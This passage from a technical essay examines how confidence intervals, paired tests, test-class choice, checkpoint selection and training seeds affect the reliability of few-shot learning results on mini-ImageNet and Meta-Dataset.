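Many of the leads in the dispute over meta-learning are only one or two percentage points. Papers usually support such a lead with a 95% confidence interval, the "±" after each score. On mini-ImageNet, this interval measures the uncertainty from randomly sampling test tasks from a fixed set of photographs. It doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test photographs, and it narrows as researchers run more tasks on the same photographs.

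### How researchers compute the interval

Suppose a system scores accuracies A₁ to A_T on T test tasks, with mean Ā. The standard deviation s measures how much accuracy varies from task to task:

s² = Σ(Aₜ − Ā)² / (T − 1).

If the tasks are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, or about T·s². Dividing the sum by T to get the mean divides the variance by T², which leaves s²/T. The square root, s/√T, is the standard error. It is the typical distance between Ā and the average that an unlimited number of tasks would give. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent values follows a roughly normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. This gives the usual interval:

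Ā ± 1.96 s/√T.

If researchers repeated the test many times with new random tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the long-run average.

The formula can also be used to calculate the spread s from a published interval. ProtoNet's published 5-shot score is 68.20 ± 0.66% over 600 tasks, so s = 0.66 × √600 / 1.96, or about 8.2 points. Its 1-shot interval of ±0.78 implies a spread of about 9.7 points. The table below shows how the interval would shrink with more tasks, using the 5-shot spread. The last column shows how many times each test image would be used on average, given 100 images per task and 12,000 test images.

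| Test tasks | Interval | Appearances per test image |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | ±0.66 | 5 |
| 2,000 | ±0.36 | 17 |
| 10,000 | ±0.16 | 83 |

Going from 600 to 10,000 tasks cuts the interval to a quarter of its width without adding any test images. Some published intervals are narrower still. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* lists LEO's 1-shot score as 61.76 ± 0.08%. If scores had a spread of 10 points between tasks, getting ±0.08 from the usual formula would take about 60,000 tasks, and each test image would appear 400 times on average.

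Whether a small gain looks real can depend on the number of test tasks. In *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty*, Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues (2021) sampled training tasks so that easy and hard ones were equally common. They tested FEAT, a distance-based method, with and without this change on 10,000 mini-ImageNet tasks. The change raised the 5-shot score from 81.17 ± 0.14% to 81.54 ± 0.14%, and the two intervals do not overlap. With 600 tasks, the same spread in per-task scores would give intervals of about ±0.57, too wide to separate scores that differ by 0.37 points.

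### Standard deviation or standard error

Dhillon and colleagues encourage researchers to report the standard deviation as well as the interval. They reconstructed the standard deviation for several published methods from the mean, the interval and the number of tasks, and drew box plots of 1-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet. The boxes overlap heavily, so Dhillon and colleagues suggest that progress may be "illusory".

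The standard deviation is useful to someone who has a single task to solve. ProtoNet's 5-shot accuracy averages 68% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so it would be below 60% or above 76% on roughly a third of tasks. If a method with the same standard deviation and a two-point higher average were tested on a separate random task, it would beat ProtoNet only about 57% of the time.

However, two methods can have different average accuracies even when the standard deviation across tasks is large. For example, one method could beat another by exactly two points on every task while both had a standard deviation of eight points. Their box plots would overlap almost completely. To find out which method has the higher average, researchers need the standard error of the difference. The box plots show that the gains are small compared with the variation between tasks, but not that the gains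 are zero.

Part of the standard deviation also comes from the small number of query images. When Dhillon and colleagues tested transductive fine-tuning over 1,000 tasks, the interval was ±0.69 with 15 query images per class and ±1.55 with one. These intervals imply standard deviations of about 11 and 25 points. With one query image per class, a task has only five query images, so its accuracy must be a multiple of 20% and varies from task to task even if all the tasks are equally hard.

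If every task were equally hard and each of the 75 query images had a 68.2% chance of a correct label, ProtoNet's accuracy would have a standard deviation across tasks of √(0.682 × 0.318 / 75), or 5.4 points. The observed standard deviation is 8.2 points. Subtracting the variances and taking the square root leaves roughly six points for differences in task difficulty.

Dhillon and colleagues propose measuring this difficulty directly. They define the hardness of a task as

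Ω = (1/N_q) Σ log[(1 − p)/p],

where p is the probability that a reference classifier gives to a query image's correct label and N_q is the number of query images. The reference classifier uses a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, so a task's hardness does not depend on the method under test. Accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as hardness increases. They fit a line for each method, over tasks with different numbers of classes and shots, and compare the areas under the lines. On mini-ImageNet, the area was 208 for transductive fine-tuning and 194 for the same classifier before fine-tuning. This summarises many test settings in one number, but it depends on a reference network that has itself trained on mini-ImageNet's novel classes.

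### Why overlapping intervals do not prove equality

Readers often compare two scores by checking whether their intervals overlap. This rule is too strict, because two independent errors are rarely both large and in opposite directions. Their variances add, so if the half-widths are c₁ and c₂, the half-width for the difference is √(c₁² + c₂²). If both half-widths equal c, this is about 1.41c, while the overlap rule requires the scores to differ by 2c.

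In a mini-ImageNet example from Arnold and colleagues, ProtoNet with cosine similarity and ResNet-12 had a 1-shot accuracy of 52.85 ± 0.64% with ordinary training tasks and 53.90 ± 0.63% with their new way of drawing tasks. The two intervals overlap, since the first ends at 53.49% and the second begins at 53.27%. But the interval for the difference, 1.05 ± 0.90 points, excludes zero.

Treating overlapping intervals as proof of no significant difference is a common mistake in other fields. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which most scientists judged two methods equivalent because their error bars overlapped, although the difference was significant. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* (2026) lists the overlap rule among common misreadings of confidence intervals. In the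 simulations of *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking 84% intervals for overlap came closest to an ordinary test at the 5% level. This fits the algebra for two estimates with equal standard errors, whose difference reaches the 5% level at 1.96 × √2 standard errors. Intervals that just touch at that gap each extend 1.39 standard errors from their estimate, which makes them about 83% intervals. If two equal 95% intervals do not overlap, the p-value is below 0.6%, well under the 5% threshold.

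An interval for the difference that includes zero does not prove that two methods are equal either. MetaOptNet's published 5-shot score is 78.63 ± 0.46%, and inductive fine-tuning with WRN-28-10 scored 78.17 ± 0.49%. The difference is 0.46 ± 0.67 points, so on such tasks MetaOptNet could truly be more than a point ahead or slightly behind. To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers would have to choose a margin, say half a point either side of zero, and find that the whole interval for the difference lies within it.

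### Closed and open intervals

The usual formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks drawn from the same 12,000 photographs share images, so they are independent only if the photographs are treated as fixed. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, call the resulting interval "closed". It accounts for how much the score would vary if the test were repeated with new random tasks from the same images. An "open" interval also accounts for variation from using new images from the same source.

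The difference follows from splitting the variance of the average score. Let D stand for the set of test images. Then

Var(Ā) = E[Var(A | D)]/T + Var(E[A | D]).

The first term is the variation in accuracy between tasks drawn from one set of images, divided by the number of tasks T, so it goes to zero as T grows. The second term is the variation in a method's average accuracy between sets of images, and running more tasks does not reduce it. The closed interval estimates only the first term.

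Lafargue and colleagues estimate the open interval from tasks that share no images. They pick five classes at random, draw the support and query images, remove those images from the pool and repeat until fewer than five classes have enough images for another task. Because some test sets yield only a few tasks, they replace 1.96 with the larger critical value from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from a small sample.

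### Results on nine test sets

Lafargue and colleagues compared the two kinds of interval on nine of the ten test sets in Meta-Dataset, leaving out ImageNet. They used two pre-trained extractors, CLIP and DINO, and three adaptation methods: logistic regression, the nearest class mean and fine-tuning. Each task was 5-way 5-shot with 15 query images per class, or 100 images in total, and the closed intervals come from 600 tasks. The table gives the scores for logistic regression on CLIP features. The third column is the number of images divided by 100, which is the largest number of non-overlapping tasks possible for each test set.

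| Test set | Images | Most tasks possible | Closed (%) | Open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | 840 | 8 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Flowers | 1,425 | 14 | 98.30 ± 0.23 | 99.39 ± 0.84 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 15 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| CUB (birds) | 1,770 | 17 | 96.85 ± 0.28 | 97.24 ± 1.88 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | 131 | 90.55 ± 0.49 | 91.04 ± 0.89 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 134 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 |
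| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 392 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| MSCOCO | 151,545 | 1,515 | 72.27 ± 0.78 | 67.97 ± 0.63 |
| Quickdraw (sketches) | 7,710,295 | 77,102 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

On the smallest test sets, the open interval is several times as wide as the closed one, which changes the conclusion on textures. With logistic regression, DINO scores 3.7 points higher than CLIP in the closed test, and their intervals are far apart. In the open test, DINO leads by 2.1 points, but each score has an interval of more than four points, so the intervals overlap.

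On MSCOCO and Quickdraw, the open interval is narrower only because it is computed from more tasks. The 600 closed tasks on Quickdraw use at most 60,000 of 7.7 million images, so they rarely share an image, and their interval is close to an open interval. Lafargue and colleagues accept that the usual interval is a fair approximation for test sets this large.

Over the 36 pairs of intervals in the preprint's table, the open interval is on average 4.0 times as wide as the closed one. The preprint's text states the reverse, that closed intervals are on average 3.8 times larger than open ones. The abstract of the journal version also says that the usual method underestimates the intervals, so the sentence in the preprint most likely swaps the two terms.

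The average scores shift too, and on some test sets the shift is too large to be chance. On Traffic Signs, CLIP with logistic regression drops by six points, although both intervals are below one point. The sampling procedure probably explains the shift. The closed test gives every class the same chance of appearing in every task. In the open test, small classes run out of images first, so later tasks come only from the large ones, which then get more weight in the average. Lafargue and colleagues note that such datasets are often unbalanced.

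This explanation fits Omniglot, where every character has 20 images and the average barely changes. It cannot explain the drop on Aircraft, whose classes are all the same size, but the open test there has only 15 tasks, so chance could explain most of the drop. A test on equally sized classes from Traffic Signs would show whether the explanation is correct.

### How a paired test works

Open intervals are honest about the images but often too wide to separate two methods. A paired test recovers some of the lost precision by running both methods on identical tasks and analysing the differences. Suppose two methods each classify 100 query images in five tasks (invented numbers):

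| Task | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 2 | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| 3 | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| 4 | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| 5 | 73 | 72 | 1 |
| Mean | 68 | 66 | 2 |

Each method's accuracy varies by more than nine points between tasks. With so few tasks, the separate intervals are about 68 ± 12 and 66 ± 11, which overlap so much that they give almost no evidence about which method is better. The differences between the two methods on each task vary by only one point, and their interval is 2 ± 1.2. Task 3 is hard and task 4 is easy for both methods, and subtracting one accuracy from the other removes this shared difficulty.

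In general, if the two methods have standard deviations s_A and s_B and their accuracies have correlation ρ, then

Var(A − B) = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B.

If two methods' accuracies have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ across tasks, the variance of their difference is 2s²(1 − ρ) when both are tested on the same tasks and 2s² when they are tested on separate ones. Pairing therefore multiplies the width of the interval for the difference by √(1 − ρ). Lafargue and colleagues plotted the accuracies of two combinations of extractor and adaptation method on Traffic Signs and found a correlation of 0.675. Since √0.325 is 0.57, pairing would make the interval 43% narrower. Matching that precision without pairing would take about three times as many tasks.

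Pairing and open sampling are separate choices. Researchers can run a paired test on 10,000 overlapping tasks, but the result then applies only to the images used. Lafargue and colleagues run their paired tests on non-overlapping tasks.

### Why methods find the same tasks hard

Pairing helps only if the methods succeed and fail on similar tasks. Arnold and colleagues tested whether they do, using 10,000 mini-ImageNet tasks (5-way, 1-shot). They measured a task's difficulty by a model's loss on the query images, which is high when the model gives the correct labels low probabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty for each model and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

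The correlation in task difficulty was above 0.65 for every pair of the four methods used to train Conv-4: MAML, ANIL (a variant of MAML that adapts only the last layer), and ProtoNet with either cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. Between Conv-4 and ResNet-12 trained with the same method, the correlation was 0.72 for ProtoNet with cosine similarity, 0.58 for MAML, 0.57 for ProtoNet with Euclidean distance and 0.49 for ANIL. The 50 easiest and 50 hardest tasks also stayed easy and hard as the network improved during training.

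These correlations are expected, because a task with five similar classes or an unrepresentative support image is hard for every method. They are rank correlations of losses, so they cannot be used directly in the formula for accuracy. If the accuracies had correlations between 0.49 and 0.72, pairing would narrow the interval by 29% to 47%. The lower correlations come from comparisons between extractors, which suggests that pairing helps most when the methods share an extractor.

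### How many comparisons pairing settles

The two extractors and three adaptation methods combine into six systems, which gives 15 pairs to compare on each test set and 135 across all test sets. Lafargue and colleagues found a conclusive difference in 114 of these comparisons using closed intervals, 57 using open intervals, and 94 using paired tests on the open tasks.

In 27 of the 114 cases, the closed result and the paired test were conclusive but the open result was not. In 12 others, the paired test did not confirm the closed result. If no systems really differed, 135 tests at the 5% level would still produce about seven conclusive results, so a few of the 94 may be false positives.

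The rise from 57 to 94 overstates the effect of pairing because Lafargue and colleagues required non-overlapping intervals for the unpaired comparisons. On Omniglot, fine-tuned CLIP scored 92.83 ± 0.91% and DINO with logistic regression scored 94.12 ± 0.79%. They count this comparison as inconclusive because the intervals overlap, although the unpaired interval for the difference is 1.29 ± 1.21 points, which excludes zero. For two equal intervals of ±c and a correlation of 0.675, the gap needed for a conclusive result is 2c under the overlap rule, 1.41c with an unpaired test and 0.81c with a paired test. About half of this reduction would therefore come from replacing the overlap rule with an unpaired test, which doesn't require identical tasks.

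Pairing matters most when two adaptation methods share an extractor, because their scores are close. Lafargue and colleagues made 36 comparisons of fine-tuning with either logistic regression or the nearest class mean on the same extractor. Open intervals separated the methods in only one comparison, while paired tests separated them in 18. Fine-tuning was worse in 14 of these and better in four. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, had found fine-tuning better than both alternatives with ResNet-12 extractors on mini-ImageNet. Lafargue and colleagues caution that their result depends on their fine-tuning settings, so the paired tests show a difference between these configurations, but not which method is better when well tuned.

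A paired test cannot separate two systems that both label every query image correctly, because all differences are zero and the interval has zero width. Lafargue and colleagues report a difference of 0.000 ± 0.000 on bird photographs between fine-tuning and the nearest class mean with DINOv2 features, but harder photographs could still separate the two methods. On textures, each comparison uses at most eight tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the central limit theorem are usually much too narrow on small tests of language models. Student's t-distribution reduces this problem by widening the interval, by about a fifth with eight tasks, but it still assumes that the task accuracies are roughly normal.

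A paired test also requires each method's accuracy on every task, which a score copied from an older paper does not provide. The code released with the study includes task-by-task results for this purpose.

### The reversal on Traffic Signs

On Traffic Signs, DINO with fine-tuning was significantly better than CLIP with the nearest class mean in the closed test, but significantly worse in the paired test. The open intervals were inconclusive. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can perform better on a particular dataset but worse on the wider distribution from which the dataset was drawn.

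Their data support a different explanation. Pairing cannot reverse a result on its own, because the mean of the differences always equals the difference of the means. The average scores must have changed between the two tests, and the results for fine-tuning show such a change:

| System on Traffic Signs | Closed (%) | Open (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuning | 83.64 ± 0.85 | 76.69 ± 0.96 |
| DINO, fine-tuning | 84.20 ± 0.92 | 74.93 ± 1.23 |

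DINO loses 9.3 points and CLIP loses 7.0, so their order changes before any pairing. Both tests draw on the same photographs but differ in how often each class appears, so the reversal probably reflects the greater weight of large classes in the open test. It is therefore weak evidence that closed intervals favour the wrong method. It is still a useful warning, because the winner depended on a detail of task sampling that papers rarely describe.

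### What an open interval would look like on mini-ImageNet

Lafargue and colleagues did not test mini-ImageNet, so the following figures are calculated from published results. A 5-way 5-shot task with 15 query images per class uses 100 of the 12,000 test images, which allows 120 non-overlapping tasks. The classes are all the same size, so the later tasks would not be drawn mainly from a few large classes, as may have happened on Traffic Signs.

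With ProtoNet's spread of 8.2 points, the open interval would be 1.96 × 8.2 / √120, or about ±1.5. The table extends this to the difference between two methods with the same spread, and assumes the correlation of 0.675 from Traffic Signs for the paired test:

| Kind of interval | Tasks | One score | Difference, unpaired | Difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 600 | ±0.66 | ±0.93 | ±0.53 |
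| Closed | 10,000 | ±0.16 | ±0.23 | ±0.13 |
| Open | 120 | ±1.5 | ±2.1 | ±1.2 |

A one-point lead, the size of many published improvements, passes every closed test in the table but neither open one. The paired open test could confirm it only if the correlation between the two methods were above about 0.77. FEAT's 0.37-point gain from better training tasks is far too small to pass either open test, and so is the 0.6-point lead of MetaOptNet training over cross-entropy training that broke the strict ranking in Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning results. Both leads are well supported for mini-ImageNet's own test images but would not be established for new photographs of the same classes.

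Larger leads still exceed the open interval. For example, Sum12 beat the re-run ProtoNet by 4.5 points at 1-shot. A 1-shot task uses 80 images, so mini-ImageNet allows 150 tasks without reusing images, and the unpaired open interval for the difference would be about ±2.2 points.

The open interval of ±1.5 is probably too wide for a score averaged over 10,000 tasks. In 120 non-overlapping tasks, each photograph appears only once, as either a support or a query image, and with one set of other photographs. A lucky grouping can raise the average even if the photographs are typical. Over 10,000 tasks, each photograph appears in dozens of groupings, and this luck averages out. The remaining uncertainty from the choice of photographs is therefore larger than the closed interval of ±0.16 but smaller than ±1.5. Neither interval includes the variation from choosing different novel classes or training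 the model again.

### Choosing the number of query images

For a fixed set of test images, researchers can narrow the open interval by changing the size of the tasks. More query images make each task's accuracy more precise, but they leave fewer tasks. Suppose there are C classes with N images each, and each task has K classes with S support and Q query images per class. The number of non-overlapping tasks is then about

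T = CN / (K(Q + S)).

The variance of one task's accuracy has the form a + b/Q, where a comes from real differences between tasks and b/Q from the limited number of query images. Dividing by T gives

Var(Ā) = (K/CN)(Q + S)(a + b/Q),

which is smallest at Q = √(Sb/a). The best number of query images therefore grows with the number of shots but does not depend on the size of the dataset. Lafargue and colleagues derived this result and checked it on artificial data with two classes, where the variance followed the predicted U-shaped curve at five shots. With 20 or more shots, the narrowest interval came from a single large task.

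On the real image datasets, the best number of query images per class was one for 1-shot tasks, about five for 5-shot tasks and about seven for 10-shot tasks. Using these sizes instead of the usual 15 increased the number of conclusive paired comparisons only slightly, from 94 to 97.

On mini-ImageNet, too, using five query images per class would allow 240 non-overlapping 5-shot tasks instead of 120, but each task's accuracy would be less precise. By the rough split of ProtoNet's spread above, the open interval would shrink only from about ±1.5 to ±1.4. Pairing narrows the interval for the difference between two methods far more.

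Smaller query sets can also lower the score of a transductive method. Transductive fine-tuning scored 68.11% with 15 query images per class and 66.94% with one. Researchers who compare transductive with inductive methods should therefore choose a query set size that matches the intended use, even if another size would give a narrower interval.

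## Variation from test classes, checkpoints and training seeds

The confidence interval reported with a mini-ImageNet score is calculated for a fixed set of 20 novel classes and one trained network. The open intervals and paired tests of Lafargue and colleagues extend a result to new photographs, but not to new classes or a second training run. Another group might test on 20 other classes, save the network at a different point in training, or start from a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. Each of these choices can change a score by more than the reported interval.

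### Twenty other test classes

Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, measured how much a comparison depends on the choice of test classes. They collected 120 ImageNet classes that mini-ImageNet does not use for training or validation. On these classes they compared two trained networks, one from ProtoNet and one from a version of MetaOptNet that fits its classifier by ridge regression. The two networks differed by 0.5 points over all 120 classes. They then compared the networks on 100 random sets of 20 classes drawn from the 120.

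In 15% of the draws, the worse network came out ahead, which the paper calls a conclusion flip. In another 25%, the better network led by more than 1 point, at least double its true lead. So in 40 of 100 possible versions of the benchmark, a reader would have picked the worse network or greatly overestimated the better one's lead.

They repeated the experiment with other pools of classes, with networks trained on tiered-ImageNet, and with ordinary image classifiers:

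| Training classes | True gap | Classes in the pool | Test classes drawn | Order flipped | Gap exaggerated by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, mini-ImageNet | 0.5 | 120 | 20 | 15% | 25% |
| 64, mini-ImageNet | 0.5 | 552 | 20 | 20% | 24% |
| 64, mini-ImageNet | 1.0 | 552 | 20 | 10% | 12% |
| 64, tiered-ImageNet | 0.5 | 552 | 20 | 20% | 23% |
| 64, tiered-ImageNet | 0.5 | 552 | 160 | 0% | 7% |
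| 351, tiered-ImageNet | 0.5 | 552 | 20 | 9% | 15% |
| 351, tiered-ImageNet | 0.5 | 552 | 160 | 0% | 1% |
| Ordinary classification | 0.5 | – | – | 3% | 1% |

Setlur and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that a larger pool makes comparisons less reliable. With only 100 draws per row, each flip rate has a standard error of about four points, so the rise from 15% to 20% may be chance. The drop from 20% to zero with 160 test classes is much too large to be chance. A true gap of 1 point halves the flip rate, but the worse classifier still wins in one draw out of ten.

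The last row needs some care because the ordinary classification experiment redraws photographs, while the few-shot experiment redraws classes. For ordinary classification, Setlur and colleagues trained two networks to recognise the 64 base classes and tested them on random sets of 100 new photographs per class. The contrast therefore reflects the kind of sampling more than the kind of learning, since 6,400 photographs are a much larger sample than 20 classes.

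A single score varies much more than the gap between two methods. According to the appendix of *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, ProtoNet's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.49 points across random sets of 20 classes from the pool of 120. About 95% of such scores would fall within ±4.9 points of the average, a range more than seven times as wide as the ±0.66 that Snell and colleagues reported for 5-shot ProtoNet.

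The flip and exaggeration rates give a rough estimate of how much the gap varies. If the gap is normally distributed around 0.5 points, a flip rate of 15% implies a standard deviation of 0.48 points, and an exaggeration rate of 25% implies 0.74. A standard deviation of about 0.6 points is only a quarter of the spread of ProtoNet's own score. The two methods must therefore score low on the same sets of classes, with a correlation above 0.95 if their scores vary equally.

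*Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon, 2020) measured how much mini-ImageNet's novel classes overlap in the feature vectors of two extractors, a WRN-28-10 and a DenseNet. The two patterns of overlap had a correlation of 0.93, so the two networks are likely to confuse the same pairs of classes.

So most of the variation from the choice of classes is common to two methods tested on the same 20 classes. The gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which gives a margin of about ±1.2 points. On mini-ImageNet's standard novel classes, Setlur and colleagues got 76.22% from ProtoNet, 77.20% from MetaOptNet with ridge regression and 77.72% from the usual MetaOptNet, which uses a support vector machine (SVM). Only the SVM version's lead over ProtoNet exceeds the margin, although the printed intervals of about ±0.15 don't overlap for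 any of the three. For methods tested on different classes, such as those of the 2016 and 2017 versions of mini-ImageNet, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

### Why 20,000 tasks did not help

Setlur and colleagues ran 20,000 tasks for every draw of classes, so hardly any of the flips came from task sampling. With ProtoNet's spread of 8.2 points between tasks, 20,000 tasks reduce the standard error from task sampling to 0.06 points. But extra tasks cannot make up for a small set of classes or photographs. The spread between sets of classes stays at 2.49 points because all the tasks for a given set draw on the same 20 classes. Those classes allow only 15,504 combinations of five, so 20,000 tasks use each combination more than once on average.

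Only testing on more classes reduces this spread, so Setlur and colleagues recommend using tiered-ImageNet or Meta-Dataset alongside small benchmarks with 20 novel classes.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers usually test only one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, and choose it by its accuracy on the validation classes. This works well in ordinary classification, where the validation and test images show the same classes, but mini-ImageNet uses different classes for each, so the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy may not be the most accurate on the test classes.

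On FC100, Setlur and colleagues compared the checkpoint chosen on the validation classes with the one that scored highest on the novel classes. The chosen checkpoint was worse by 1.2 points for ridge regression, 1.1 for the SVM version of MetaOptNet, 0.9 for first-order MAML and 0.7 for ProtoNet. The best possible scores of these methods often differ by less than 1.5 points.

These losses overstate the effect on a comparison, because every method loses something and only the difference between the losses changes the gap. The largest such difference here is 0.5 points. Picking the best checkpoint on the novel classes would be unfair because it means choosing on the test set, but Bontonou and colleagues write that few-shot researchers often tune their settings that way. On FC100, choosing checkpoints on the test set would give a method an advantage of up to 1.2 points over a competitor that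 did not.

On mini-ImageNet, the problem appeared late in training. Setlur and colleagues trained ProtoNet on tasks with all 64 base classes. After epoch 30, accuracy on the novel classes began to fall while accuracy on the validation classes did not. They compared the two rankings of the later checkpoints with Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs,

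and got about −0.12. For a random pair of late checkpoints, the validation classes therefore picked the better one 44% of the time, slightly less often than a coin toss would. Late checkpoints can be nearly equal in accuracy, so some of this disorder may be harmless. The correlations were also weak on CIFAR-FS and FC100. They were consistently higher for ordinary image classification, and for a few-shot benchmark whose validation and test tasks came from the same source.

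An alternative is to choose the checkpoint on new photographs of the base classes. The appendix of *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* compares the two rules:

| Basis for choosing the checkpoint | ProtoNet, tiered-ImageNet | MetaOptNet (SVM), CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of base classes | 80.45 | 80.49 |
| Validation classes | 80.05 | 82.65 |
| Novel classes, with hindsight | 80.45 | 82.79 |

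Choosing the checkpoint on base classes gave the best one on tiered-ImageNet but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on CIFAR-FS, where the network kept improving on its training classes after it had started to get worse on new ones. Choosing it on validation classes gave a checkpoint close to the best on both datasets. A poorly chosen checkpoint can also affect other decisions, for example by making the better of two learning rates look worse when researchers compare them using one checkpoint from each.

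### Rankings on the training classes

The mismatch between classes also affects what a mini-ImageNet score can show about meta-learning ("learning to learn"). Mini-ImageNet's training and test tasks come from different distributions, although much of the theory assumes they come from the same one. A 5-way task drawn at random from the 84 base and novel classes has a 15,504 in 30.9 million chance, or about one in 2,000, of containing only novel classes, so a test set made entirely of such tasks would almost never arise by chance.

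Setlur and colleagues tested methods under the conditions that the theory assumes by building new tasks from about 700 unused ImageNet images per base class. ProtoNet came first on these tasks, followed by ridge regression, the SVM version of MetaOptNet and first-order MAML. On the novel classes, the order of the first three was reversed. A supervised baseline and Meta-Baseline beat all four methods on the novel classes, but neither beat ProtoNet on the base classes.

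They also used a collection of shoe photographs, in which each task is to decide whether a shoe has two particular attributes, such as an ankle strap and a high heel. The training and test pairs came from the same list of attributes. In the last column below, the test attributes were new.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet, novel classes | Shoes, same attributes | Shoes, new attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
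| ProtoNet | 76.22 | 86.58 | 74.67 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge regression | 77.20 | 85.56 | 73.50 |
| MetaOptNet, SVM | 77.72 | 85.12 | 72.84 |
| MAML, first-order | 75.96 | 80.14 | 68.12 |

Setlur and colleagues cite the difference between the first two columns as evidence that rankings change when test tasks resemble training tasks. The last column weakens this evidence, because ProtoNet also leads on new attributes. Something else about the shoe tasks, such as having two classes instead of five, may favour ProtoNet. The results on new photographs of mini-ImageNet's base classes are stronger evidence, because the dataset and the trained networks stay the same and only the test classes change.

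A higher mini-ImageNet score therefore shows that a method does better on 20 classes it was not trained on. This requires features that transfer as well as learning to learn in the theory's sense, so a higher score does not show that the method is better at learning to learn. Supervised pre-training's lead over episodic training is in this combined skill. Some training techniques improve one part at the expense of the other. For instance, ProtoNet was more accurate on novel classes but less accurate on base classes when trained on 20-way tasks instead of 5-way tasks.

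Setlur and colleagues go further and argue that a method that improves on new classes but gets worse on the training classes has in some sense failed to learn what the training tasks have in common. That seems too harsh. Someone who wants to classify new species cares about transfer, and a network can do well on 64 familiar classes by using features that distinguish only those 64. It is easier to accept their narrower recommendation that researchers who make claims about tasks like the training tasks should test on such tasks.

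### Validating on a single task

Users of a few-shot classifier face a harder version of the checkpoint problem because they have one task and a few labelled images, usually with none left over to check the result. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) tested how well users could estimate accuracy from the support set alone. They ran five methods with Conv-4 on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks and compared each estimate with the accuracy on a large query set.

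The best estimates came from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the 25 support images into five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been tested. For ProtoNet, the average estimate over all tasks was 63.98%, close to the true average of 66.12%. On individual tasks, however, the estimates were off by an average of 9.0 points for ProtoNet and R2D2, 11.5 for Baseline++, 13.0 for the plain baseline and 13.6 for MAML.

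Most of ProtoNet's error is hard to avoid. With 25 test predictions, each with a 66% chance of being correct, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.66 × 0.34 / 25), or 9.5 points, and an average error of about 7.6 points. Leaving out one image at a time gives much larger errors, averaging 16.1 points for ProtoNet and 42.8 for Baseline++. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that class imbalance causes the larger errors, since the omitted image's class has four training images while every other class has five.

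A correct ranking is enough to choose between methods, even if the accuracy estimates are off. When Shimabucoro and colleagues chose among the five methods separately for each mini-ImageNet task, the best selection rule averaged 64.34%, below the 66.12% from always using ProtoNet. Choosing with the query labels gave 71.40%, which shows that the best method varies from task to task, although choosing and measuring on the same images inflates that figure. On CIFAR-FS, selection helped, with 73.44% against 72.06% for the best single method.

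In the journal version, Shimabucoro, Chavhan and colleagues (2024) still find accuracy estimates for single tasks unreliable, but conclude that existing methods provide enough information to select a few-shot learner for each task. The 2023 results support this for CIFAR-FS and for one kind of tuning on mini-ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 59.36% to 62.11% when cross-validation set the plain baseline's regularisation strength separately for each task.

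### Training the network again

Most mini-ImageNet scores come from one trained network. Researchers have to repeat the training with different seeds to find out how much the score varies between runs.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) developed a general method for measuring this variation, using five tasks from image analysis, language and biology. They changed one source of randomness at a time, keeping everything else fixed, and trained 200 times. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much, and so did changing the order of the training examples or repeating the hyperparameter search. None of the five tasks was few-shot, so these proportions may not hold for mini-ImageNet.

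Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019), in *DECoVaC*, did measure seed effects on mini-ImageNet. They trained MatchingNet, ProtoNet and TADAM, a method that adjusts the extractor to each task, with two optimisers. For each combination they used 10 seeds, 15 random settings per seed and 10 identical reruns, which adds up to 9,000 training runs. They then fitted a statistical model to the 5-shot accuracies:

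accuracy = average for the experiment + seed effect + settings effect + remainder.

The standard deviation was 0.56 points for the seed effect, 4.2 points for the settings effect and 2.1 points for the remainder. The settings effect is large partly because Boquet and colleagues drew learning rates and other settings at random instead of tuning them.

The estimated standard deviation between seeds, 0.56 points, is probably too low. The model assumes that each seed has the same effect on all methods and settings, but there is little reason why seed 7 should help both ProtoNet and TADAM. Any effect of a seed on one method alone ends up in the remainder, along with the noise from reruns and from the sampling of test tasks. If the whole remainder came from seeds, the standard deviation would be √(0.56² + 2.1²), or about 2.2 points. The true value for retraining one method with fixed settings probably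 lies between 0.56 and 2.2 points.

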